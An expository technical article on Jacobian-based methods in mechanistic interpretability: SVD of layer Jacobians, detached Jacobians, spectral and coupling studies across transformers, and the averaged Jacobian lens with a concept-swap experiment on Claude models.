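# Jacobian-based decompositions of computation between neural network layers

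## Layers, Jacobians and the choice of basis

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list is the output. For a language model, the output is a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from the intermediate numbers what algorithm a trained network carries out. This requires choosing the units in which to describe each layer. The individual numbers are the obvious choice, but a list of numbers is also a point in a space, and the same point can be described along many different sets of axes, each called a basis. Most methods for choosing a basis use only the positions of the points, while Jacobian-based decompositions use information about how a small change in one layer alters a later layer.

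### Transformers, activations and neurons

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the design as a series of blocks around a running sum called the residual stream. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each block then contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back to the stream. Attention layers move information between the streams of different tokens. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into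 scores for the next token.

An activation is the vector that a layer produces for one input, or for one token of that input. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP layer's hidden activation typically has four times as many dimensions as the residual stream.

Those middle numbers, taken just after the nonlinear function, are the ones researchers usually call neurons, and they differ from the coordinates of the stream in one important way. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a network with exactly the same behaviour. The stream's own coordinates therefore have no special standing. Inside the MLP the same trick fails, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call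 this a privileged basis, and they point out that it gives features a reason to line up with neurons but no guarantee that they will. (A feature, here and below, is a direction or dictionary entry that one treats as a single unit of what a layer represents.)

Features often don't line up with individual neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One possible cause is a harmless rotation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of two features lying along the axes of two neurons. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but no information is lost and the two directions are still at right angles. In that case, the right rotation solves the problem. The other possible cause, which no rotation can undo, is superposition, where a layer represents more features than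 it has dimensions by having only a few active at once.

Neurons are also a stronger baseline than their reputation suggests, at least inside the MLP. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of units that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced subject-verb agreement almost perfectly, which is about as compact as circuits built from the learned dictionaries described below. In the first round of tests, circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis, were about a hundred times larger than neuron circuits.

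### The Jacobian between two layers

Write $f^{l}$ for the features of one layer and $f^{l+1}$ for those of the next. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives

$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial f_i^{\,l+1}}{\partial f_j^{\,l}}.$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Jacobian $J$ is the rate at which feature $i$ of the next layer changes with feature $j$ of the current layer when the other current-layer features are held fixed. Column $j$ therefore lists the effects of feature $j$ on the next layer, and row $i$ lists the effects of the current layer's features on feature $i$. For a small change $\delta$ in the current layer, the next layer changes by approximately $J\delta$, which is the best linear approximation near the point where $J$ is computed.

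If a layer is linear, its Jacobian is just its weight matrix, whatever the input. Wherever a layer is nonlinear the Jacobian changes with the input. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $x=(1,1)$ the two neurons receive 4 and 4. Both are positive, so ReLU does nothing and the Jacobian is $W$. At $x=(1,-0.5)$ they receive 2.5 and −0.5. The second neuron outputs zero and goes on outputting zero under any small change, so the bottom row of the Jacobian vanishes:

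$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A network thus has a separate Jacobian for every input. In a transformer, attention makes the features at one token depend on earlier tokens as well, so each Jacobian entry needs indices for two token positions in addition to $i$ and $j$.

### Singular value decomposition on a small example

Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a matrix as $J=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, which is a rotation, a scaling of each axis, and another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. The columns of $V$, called the right singular vectors, are the input directions ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. The columns of $U$ are the output directions the matrix maps them to, and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the amplification factors, or singular values.

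Apply this to the first Jacobian above, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). In the neuron basis all four entries are non-zero, so each input influences each output. Now feed in the direction $v_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The result is $(4,4)/\sqrt2$, which is $4v_1$. The direction $v_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ gives $(2,-2)/\sqrt2$, which is $2v_2$. Described along $v_1$ and $v_2$ on both sides, the same map is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

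The SVD has reduced four connections to two without approximation. For a single matrix, no change of basis can leave fewer connections, because a matrix of rank $r$ has at least $r$ non-zero entries, changing basis preserves the rank, and the SVD form has exactly $r$. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) note in *The Local Interaction Basis* that the SVD basis at a single data point always gives the sparsest interactions, but say they have no proof of this for a basis shared by a whole dataset.

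That gap is serious, and the toy layer already shows why. At the other input, $x=(1,-0.5)$, the Jacobian has only two non-zero entries in the neuron basis. Along $v_1$ and $v_2$ it becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with all four entries filled. The change of basis that halved the number of connections at one input has doubled it at another.

The example is also unusually simple because $W$ is symmetric, so its input and output directions are the same. In general, $U$ and $V$ differ. A layer in the middle of a network gets one set of directions from the Jacobian before it and another from the Jacobian after it, and the two sets need not agree.

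SVD also finds directions that have no effect. At $x=(1,-0.5)$, a small step along $(1,-3)$ changes the first neuron by $3-3=0$, and the second neuron is off. The singular value for that direction is zero, so at this input one could drop it without changing the next layer.

### Bases and dictionaries fitted to activations

The standard way to choose a basis from activations is principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean from the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and forms the covariance matrix $\frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) explains that the first singular vector of this matrix is the direction along which the data vary most, and that the first $k$ together span the $k$-dimensional subspace with the most variance. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) notes that PCA and SVD are so closely related that people often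 use the names interchangeably. The Jacobian methods differ from PCA in that they apply SVD to a matrix of derivatives instead of activations.

PCA and the SVD of the Jacobian can rank directions in opposite orders. Suppose the inputs to the toy layer all leave the second neuron off and vary much more along $(1,-3)$ than along $(3,1)$. PCA then ranks $(1,-3)$ first, while the SVD of the Jacobian ranks it last because the next layer does not respond to it.

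PCA also returns at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few under superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions and read them back through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles, much as PCA would, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

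Shi and colleagues work through a small example in which two independent features are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores both in a single number, $h=f_1-f_2$. The readouts $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recover $f_1$ and $f_2$ exactly unless both are 1. They recover a fraction $1-\frac{p}{1-p}$ of each feature's variance, which approaches 1 as the features get rarer. The best linear readout recovers half of the variance for any $p$.

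To recover such features one needs an overcomplete dictionary, a set of feature directions larger than the number of dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use the form

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

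The first formula scores every dictionary entry against the activation $x$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second formula computes the reconstruction $\hat x$ by adding up the directions of the remaining entries, each weighted by its score. Both the dictionary entries and their values in $z$ are called the SAE's latents. The main training loss is the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Because many latents otherwise stop activating, Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss that uses these dead latents to model the leftover error $x-\hat x$. Earlier SAEs used a ReLU instead of TopK and added a penalty on the sum of the latents, with the side effect of shrinking the active latents. The largest TopK autoencoder in the paper has 16 million latents and works on activations from GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted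 text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

None of these objectives includes the next layer. PCA uses the covariance of $x$, the two TopK losses use $x$ and reconstructions made from the latents, and the older loss adds the size of $z$. A dictionary with few connections to the next layer therefore scores no better than one with many. Squared error also weights directions by their variance rather than by how much they matter downstream. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Braun and others in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents on a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained partly to preserve the model's output used two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the output.

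None of this proves that ordinary dictionaries have dense connections. Their connections could still be sparse as a by-product, but this has to be measured.

### Sparse activations, sparse connections, sparse weights

People use the word "sparse" for three different properties in this area, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Activations are sparse when few features are non-zero on any one input, which TopK enforces. Connections are sparse when few edges are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, where an edge is the measured influence of one feature on one feature in the next layer considered. This is also called interaction sparsity. The toy layer shows that a change of basis can make connections sparser but activations less sparse. At the input $(1,0)$ both neurons are on, so the Jacobian is again $W$. The neuron basis has four connections and one active input coordinate.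 The SVD basis has only two connections, but the input becomes $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, so both coordinates are active.

If one TopK SAE is trained on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, each with 32 active latents, a single token can have up to $32\times32=1{,}024$ connections between active latents. Neither SAE's training loss depends on how many there are. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) start from this observation in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They train the two SAEs together, with an added penalty on the Jacobian between their latents.

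Sparse weights are a property of the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand non-zero in the sparsest models. An edge in their circuits is a non-zero weight. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One of them, which closes a string with the matching quotation mark, needs 12 nodes and 9 edges. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. This approach requires training a new model, which is very expensive, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge that such models are unlikely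 ever to reach frontier capabilities. Changing the basis leaves the original network unchanged. For example, every weight in $W$ is non-zero, but in the right basis and at the right inputs it has only two connections.

The question for Jacobian methods is whether choosing the basis from derivatives gives connections that are both fewer and easier to understand than those between features fitted to activations alone. Having fewer connections does not guarantee that they are easier to understand. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 2 is as sparse as it can be even if $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ represents nothing a person would recognise. The methods also differ in how many features they allow. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the simpler hypothesis that a layer has no more features than dimensions but does not align them with its neurons. Farnik and colleagues kept the overcomplete dictionary,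 which allows more features than dimensions. If superposition is common in language models, the basis that Bushnaq and colleagues were looking for does not exist.

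## Decomposing a layer's linear map at a single input

The simplest Jacobian method takes the SVD of the Jacobian at one input. We run the network on that input, store the activations, and choose a starting point and an end point, which may be one layer apart or at opposite ends of the network. We then use automatic differentiation to compute the matrix of derivatives of the end point's activations with respect to the starting point's, and take its SVD. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ along the right singular vector $v_i$ moves the end point by $\sigma_i\varepsilon$ along the left singular vector $u_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the matching singular value. The right singular vectors are thus the input directions the map responds to, and the left ones are the output directions in which the response appears. For a stack of layers, the chain rule gives the Jacobian as the product of the layers'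 own Jacobians, with the last layer on the left.

Automatic differentiation produces one row of $J$ per backward pass, so computing all of $J$ for a residual stream of width 4,096 takes 4,096 passes. An iterative method such as Lanczos can find the few strongest directions from products of $J$ and $J^{\top}$ with vectors, without computing the full matrix.

In a transformer, one also has to decide whether to include the skip connection in the decomposition. Each block adds its result to the stream, so its Jacobian is $J=I+R$, where the identity $I$ comes from the skip connection and $R$ is the Jacobian of the block's own contribution. $J$ and $R$ generally have different singular vectors. When $R$ is small, the singular values of $J$ cluster around 1 and its singular vectors become nearly arbitrary, since any orthonormal basis is a valid set of singular vectors for the identity. It is safest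 to interpret only the vectors whose singular values are well separated from the rest.

### Ordinary and detached Jacobians

Researchers use the name "Jacobian" for two different matrices, which differ even for a scalar function such as GELU. GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, defined as $\mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. At $x=1$ the factor $\Phi(1)$ is 0.841, so the output is also 0.841. The derivative there is 1.083, because increasing $x$ also increases $\Phi(x)$.

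GELU's slope at an input of 1 is 1.083, which closely predicts the effect of small changes. Moving the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.109, and the slope predicts 0.108. But multiplying the input by the slope gives 1.083, which overshoots the actual output of 0.841 by 29%. Freezing GELU's input-dependent factor at 0.841 and multiplying the input by that constant reproduces the output exactly, but predicts a rise of only 0.084 for the same small step. The ordinary Jacobian consists of true slopes. The detached Jacobian is the linear map that results from freezing every input-dependent factor at its value for one input.

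The detached version for transformers comes from Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Golden runs the model as usual but instructs the differentiation software to treat certain quantities as constants:

- In activation functions, the constant is the gate. Swish, for example, is $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, and Golden freezes the sigmoid. Llama's SwiGLU layers multiply $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ by $Zx$, where $W$ and $Z$ are weight matrices. There Golden freezes the whole Swish term and leaves $Zx$ free.
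- In normalization layers, which divide the stream vector by a measure of its size, the constant is the divisor.
- In attention, the constants are the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier token. The values that the tokens pass along stay free, and they are linear in the input.

What remains is linear. If the model's linear layers have no additive bias terms, as in many open models, the output for an input sequence $x_0,\dots,x_k$ is exactly

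$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{k}J_i^{+}x_i,$$

with one detached matrix $J_i^{+}$ per input token. For a ReLU network without biases the two kinds of Jacobian coincide. In the toy layer at $x=(1,-0.5)$, the ordinary Jacobian with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0) sends $x$ to $(2.5, 0)$, which is the layer's output.

The ordinary and detached Jacobians differ most sharply for normalization. A layer that divides a vector by its length maps $(3,4)$ to $(0.6,0.8)$. Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so the slope along the input's own direction is zero, and the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by $(3,4)$ gives $(0,0)$. The detached Jacobian divides by 5 and gives $(0.6,0.8)$. Transformers have normalization layers throughout, which helps explain why the ordinary Jacobian fails to reconstruct their output.

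Freezing also omits some effects. If a direction in the residual stream affects the next block only by changing which earlier token an attention head attends to, it has no effect in the block's detached map, because the attention weights are frozen. The choice of what to freeze is also partly a convention. In SwiGLU, one could freeze $Zx$ and the sigmoid and leave $Wx$ free. The reconstruction would be just as exact, but the matrix and its singular vectors would be different.

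The phrase "locally linear" in Golden's title is a little misleading, because the detached Jacobian is valid only at the input itself, while the ordinary Jacobian describes the input's neighbourhood. Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian would be very different a short distance away. The defence is that a language model only ever receives the embeddings of actual tokens, so the points in between matter less. That is reasonable for explaining one prediction, but finding out what happens when a feature changes requires the ordinary Jacobian.

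### What the singular vectors of whole models decode to

Golden tested the reconstruction on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models, the largest being a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. The error was about a millionth the size of the output in 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit. In a revised version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden repeated the test in 64-bit arithmetic on models up to Qwen 3 14B and got relative errors below $10^{-13}$. The error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, as expected if rounding were its only source.

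This confirms the algebra and the code, but it is weak evidence that the matrix explains anything, because many matrices reproduce a single output exactly. For a one-token input $x$ with output $y$, one such matrix is $yx^{\top}/\lVert x\rVert^2$, which contains no information about how the network works. The detached Jacobian is more worth studying because it is built from the network's actual weights and gates.

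Its singular values are very uneven. Golden measures this by the stable rank,

$$R=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2},$$

which is 1 when a single direction carries everything and $d$ when $d$ directions are equally strong. (The toy matrix with singular values 4 and 2 has a stable rank of 1.25.) Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first input token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. That is remarkably low for matrices with thousands of rows. Still, a stable rank of 1.06 is compatible with one further direction about a quarter as strong as the first, or with 600 further directions each a hundredth as strong. It measures how dominant the top direction is and doesn't count the directions that matter.

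Golden interprets the singular vectors by decoding them into tokens. The left singular vectors are in the output space, so Golden uses the model's final matrix to score tokens against them. For the right singular vectors, Golden finds the tokens whose input embeddings point in the most similar direction. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading left vectors decode to "most", "first" and similar continuations. The right vectors decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear relation to the sentence.

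Part of this agreement follows directly from the math. With one input token, $J^{+}x=y$ exactly. If $J^{+}$ is also close to rank one, then $y$ must point nearly along $u_1$ (unless $x$ happens to be nearly perpendicular to $v_1$), so decoding $u_1$ gives nearly the same words as decoding the output. With several tokens the argument is less exact, but it still applies to whichever token contributes most. A leading vector that decodes to the predicted word is therefore unsurprising, and the later vectors and the intermediate layers are more informative.

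In Qwen 3 14B, which continues the same sentence with "only", the vectors for the early layers decode to gibberish. From about layer 25 they decode to "bridge", "highway" and "exit". By layer 33, the last in Golden's table, they include words for parts of a bridge ("span", "deck"), coastlines, and various places, including Edmonton, Tulsa and the Nile. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the top two directions start to turn towards those of the final layer at layer 11. Golden also sorted the vectors for the 100 phrases into types. For 21 phrases, the leading vector in both Llama and Qwen decoded to common grammatical continuations. For 33, one of Qwen's lesser vectors decoded mostly to word fragments such as "-ing" and "-ness". These interpretations are a person's readings of word lists, and any direction has some nearest tokens, so a proper test would compare the lists with those from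 random directions.

Golden reuses a matrix on a different input in only one experiment, a small steering trial. Golden computed the detached Jacobian up to a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B mentioned the bridge in sentences about Arizona and New York. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures real semantic content. Three examples are too few to establish that, and there is a simpler explanation. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 sends most inputs to multiples of the same output direction, so applying it may do little more than add a fixed "bridge" vector, which is an old technique.

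The computation is practical for short texts. A full detached Jacobian for eight tokens takes about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Golden used Lanczos iteration to compute the top 16 singular vectors for inputs of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B. Golden's printed formula for approximate GELU, which Gemma uses, has the constant 0.44715 instead of the standard 0.044715. Using the printed constant would change the frozen factor at $x=1$ from 0.841 to 0.910.

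### The spectra of ordinary Jacobians

A low rank could be a side effect of freezing. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, avoid this problem by computing ordinary Jacobians for every block of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They also had OLMo's untrained weights, which makes it possible to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

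The effective rank measures the dimension of a linear map. Dividing each squared singular value by the sum of all the squares gives shares $q_1,q_2,\dots$ that add up to 1. The effective rank is then $e^{H}$, where $H=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i$ is the entropy of the shares. It gives more weight to weaker directions than the stable rank does; for the toy matrix, the effective rank is 1.65 and the stable rank is 1.25. The last block of Llama alone has an effective rank of about 436 out of a possible 4,096, while the product of all 32 blocks has an effective rank of 6.7. The product of Gemma's 42 blocks has an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank of the full product falls from about 326 before training to about 42 after it. So stacking random layers already narrows the map substantially, and training reduces its effective rank by a further factor of about eight.

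The eigenvalues of the blocks don't explain this narrowing. Any square matrix becomes upper triangular in a suitable orthonormal basis, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal. When Fernando and Guitchounts deleted everything above the diagonal in every Llama block, the effective rank of the product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Replacing the deleted part with a random matrix of the same overall size raised it to about 216. The narrowing therefore depends on specific structure that the weights acquired in training.

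This agrees with Golden's result, obtained from a different matrix, and makes it unlikely that the concentration is an artefact of freezing. However, Fernando and Guitchounts ran each block on a single token's activation, so attention could draw only on that token and its weight was always 1. Their Jacobians are exact for that case but leave out the effect of context, which is much of what a transformer does. They also overstate the bottleneck when they describe it as an upper limit on how many independent features can pass from input to output. The effective rank summarises how unevenly the strengths are spread, and the directions beyond the first seven are weaker but not blocked. The Jacobian also describes only small changes to the input, so it does not limit what can pass when a whole token is replaced.

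### Why one input always gives sparse connections

SVD makes every Jacobian diagonal, since $U^{\top}JV=\Sigma$ for every matrix. A reduction like the toy layer's, from four connections to two, therefore can't reveal anything about a language model's organisation at a single input. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of random numbers has about 16.8 million connections, but only 4,096 when written in the basis of its own singular vectors, as many as a trained layer of the same size and full rank.

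Counting parameters shows why two rotations can always diagonalize the Jacobian at a single input. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, so one rotation for the input side and another for the output side have $d(d-1)$ in total, which equals the number of off-diagonal entries to remove. A second input adds a second Jacobian with another $d(d-1)$ off-diagonal entries but no new parameters, because both inputs share the same rotations, so sparsity is no longer guaranteed.

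There is an exact condition for two inputs. One pair of rotations makes both $J_a$ and $J_b$ diagonal only if $J_a^{\top}J_b$ and $J_aJ_b^{\top}$ are both symmetric matrices. The two Jacobians of the toy layer fail it:

$$J_aJ_b^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\6&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

No pair of rotations works for both inputs. In a real network, we can only expect approximate sparsity. How close a shared basis can get to exact sparsity depends on how the network's Jacobians vary from input to input, so it is a property of the network worth measuring.

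A high percentage of complex eigenvalues also isn't, by itself, evidence of learned structure. Fernando and Guitchounts found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of their Jacobians, averaged over inputs, come in complex pairs, and they conclude that trained transformers move information through rotations at every depth. But a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex. Adding a skip connection doesn't change this percentage, because it only adds 1 to every eigenvalue.

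### Trying the directions on other tokens and layers

A fair test takes singular vectors from one Jacobian and tries them on another. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, did this across more than 30 language models. They computed each block's ordinary Jacobian without the skip connection. They then took the top $K$ singular vectors $U'_K$ and $V'_K$ of one Jacobian and used them to rewrite another:

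$$A=U_K'^{\top}\,J\,V'_K.$$

If the two Jacobians share their leading directions, $A$ is nearly diagonal, with the top singular values of $J$ on the diagonal. In trained models, $A$ was largely diagonal, both between blocks at different depths and between different tokens of a prompt. In untrained models, it was diagonal only when a Jacobian was compared with itself, which is trivial because every matrix is diagonal in its own singular vectors. Since untrained models are the right control, this difference shows that the shared directions come from training.

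The result on tokens is more relevant here because it suggests that a single basis could serve many tokens, at least roughly. But it covers only the strongest directions, and the extent to which context tokens shared directions varied from pair to pair.

Aubry and colleagues go on to condense each comparison into a score, which they call coupling:

$$c_K=1-\frac{\lVert A-S_K\rVert_F}{\sum_{i\le K}s_i}.$$

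Here the $s_i$ are the top $K$ singular values of $J$, $S_K$ is the diagonal matrix that holds them, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is averaged over pairs of layers in each model and compared with the model's result on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard benchmarks. A linear fit has an $R^2$ of 0.8, higher than the fits for number of parameters, depth or width. Coupling also rises during the training of Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and in small image classifiers it correlates with test accuracy, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

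The correlation should be interpreted with some caution, because the score is above zero even when no directions are shared. If $A$ were zero and the top $K$ singular values were equal, the formula would give $1-1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.68 for $K=10$. In the leaderboard comparison, $K$ is a tenth of the model's width, so the same calculation gives about 0.89 for a width of 768 and 0.95 for a width of 4,096. Wider models and models with flatter spectra therefore have a higher baseline score. Width alone predicts the benchmark results less well than coupling does, so it can't explain all of the correlation, but some of the correlation may come from the shape of the spectra rather than from shared directions. Many of the models also belong to the same few families, so they are not fully independent data points. Training raises both coupling and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that one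 causes the other.

When tracing connections through several layers, it also matters whether the directions one layer writes to are the ones the next layer responds to. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the top 64 left singular vectors of each block and the top 64 right singular vectors of the next. Llama's average overlap was 0.016, the value expected for two random sets of 64 directions in 4,096 dimensions, and OLMo's was 0.032 after training. Without the skip connection, OLMo's average rose to 0.060, with some middle layers reaching 0.15, while Llama's stayed close to chance.

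This is compatible with the results of Aubry and colleagues, who mainly compared input directions with input directions and output directions with output directions. Different blocks can respond to similar parts of the stream, and write to similar parts, without the two parts being the same. But the finding is evidence against a simplified model they discuss, in which each block's input and output directions coincide and the whole network repeats one step. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama, without the skip connection, a block's own input and output directions overlapped by less than about 0.2 at every depth.

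Edges found by taking a separate SVD of each block don't join into paths, because the directions where one block's edges end are not the directions where the next block's edges begin. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) addresses this with a method from control theory that ranks the directions inside a network by a combination of how easily the input excites them and how strongly they affect the output. This gives a single ranking for each input, but the paper illustrates it only on networks with four and six hidden neurons.

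A basis that carries over from input to input may still consist of directions that people can't interpret. Aubry and colleagues show that the leading directions carry over to some extent, but they don't try to interpret them. Golden interprets the directions but computes new ones for every input, so a vector that decodes to "bridge" in one sentence has no counterpart to look for in the next.

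## Averaging Jacobians over many inputs

The simplest way to get one linear map for all inputs is to compute the Jacobian on many inputs and average the matrices entry by entry. The best-known use of this idea on language models is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They ran most of their tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

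### One direction for every token in the vocabulary

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change there can affect the final layer at token $t$ and at every later token $t'$. The J-lens averages all of these effects into one square matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

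The average runs over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. The Jacobians are ordinary, not detached. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one block short of the final layer because the last block sometimes added noise.

Their pseudocode gives every pair of positions in a prompt the same weight. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs with $t'\ge t$, and only 128 of them link a token to itself, so nearly all of the pairs in the average are for effects on later tokens. Averaging over ten prompts was enough to outperform the two older methods described below, and more prompts brought modest gains.

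To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own last steps, a normalization and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final stream into token scores:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

This replaces all the remaining layers with a single fixed matrix. If $w_c$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $c$, the score of that token is, apart from the normalization,

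$$w_c^{\top}J_\ell h_\ell=j_c^{\top}h_\ell,\qquad j_c=J_\ell^{\top}w_c.$$

The vectors $j_c$ are the rows of $W_UJ_\ell$, one for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "spider" is the direction in which a small change at layer $\ell$ most raises the score of "spider", on average over contexts and over present and future positions.

The J-lens has two predecessors. The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to a middle layer, which amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity. The tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

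Since the vocabulary is larger than the residual stream is wide, the J-lens vectors form an overcomplete dictionary, like that of a sparse autoencoder but without any training to reconstruct activations. Gurnee and colleagues look for the entries present in an activation by approximately solving

$$\min_{a}\Big\lVert h_\ell-\sum_c a_c\,j_c\Big\rVert^2\quad\text{with every } a_c\ge 0 \text{ and at most } k \text{ of them non-zero.}$$

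The number of directions in the sum, $k$, is usually 25 or below. Gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm, adds one direction at a time and readjusts the weights as it goes. This gives a less repetitive list than taking the 25 highest scores, because the vectors for related words overlap. An activation that points along "whale" also scores highly on "fish", but once "whale" is in the sum, adding "fish" barely improves the approximation. The J-space is the set of all activations that such a sum can express exactly.

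### Depth, variance and a swap experiment

The lens's readouts vary with depth. In Sonnet 4.5, they are mostly noise until about 38% of the way through the layers. From there to about 92%, they often name concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the next token, such as the intermediate results of a sum. After that, they switch to the token the model is about to produce. Several statistics change at roughly the same depths, including how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens and for how many consecutive positions the same word ranks first. However, these statistics all come from the lens itself, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers may hold content it does not detect.

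The J-space reconstructs activations very poorly. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the sum until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at around 25 vectors, which together explained at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what an equally large random set explained. They had to intervene on the small part that the J-space does capture to find out whether it matters to the model's computation.

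Their main test of this uses questions with a hidden middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After checking that "spider" showed up in the lens at middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and computed the weights $c=V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the best-fitting weights even when the two vectors are not at right angles. They then swapped the weights. If $c$ was $(2, 0.1)$, the swapped version $c'$ is $(0.1, 2)$, and the new activation is

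$$h'=h+V(c'-c).$$

Everything orthogonal to the two vectors stays the same. Applying this edit at every token changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

They repeated the swap on 50 prompts of this kind, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

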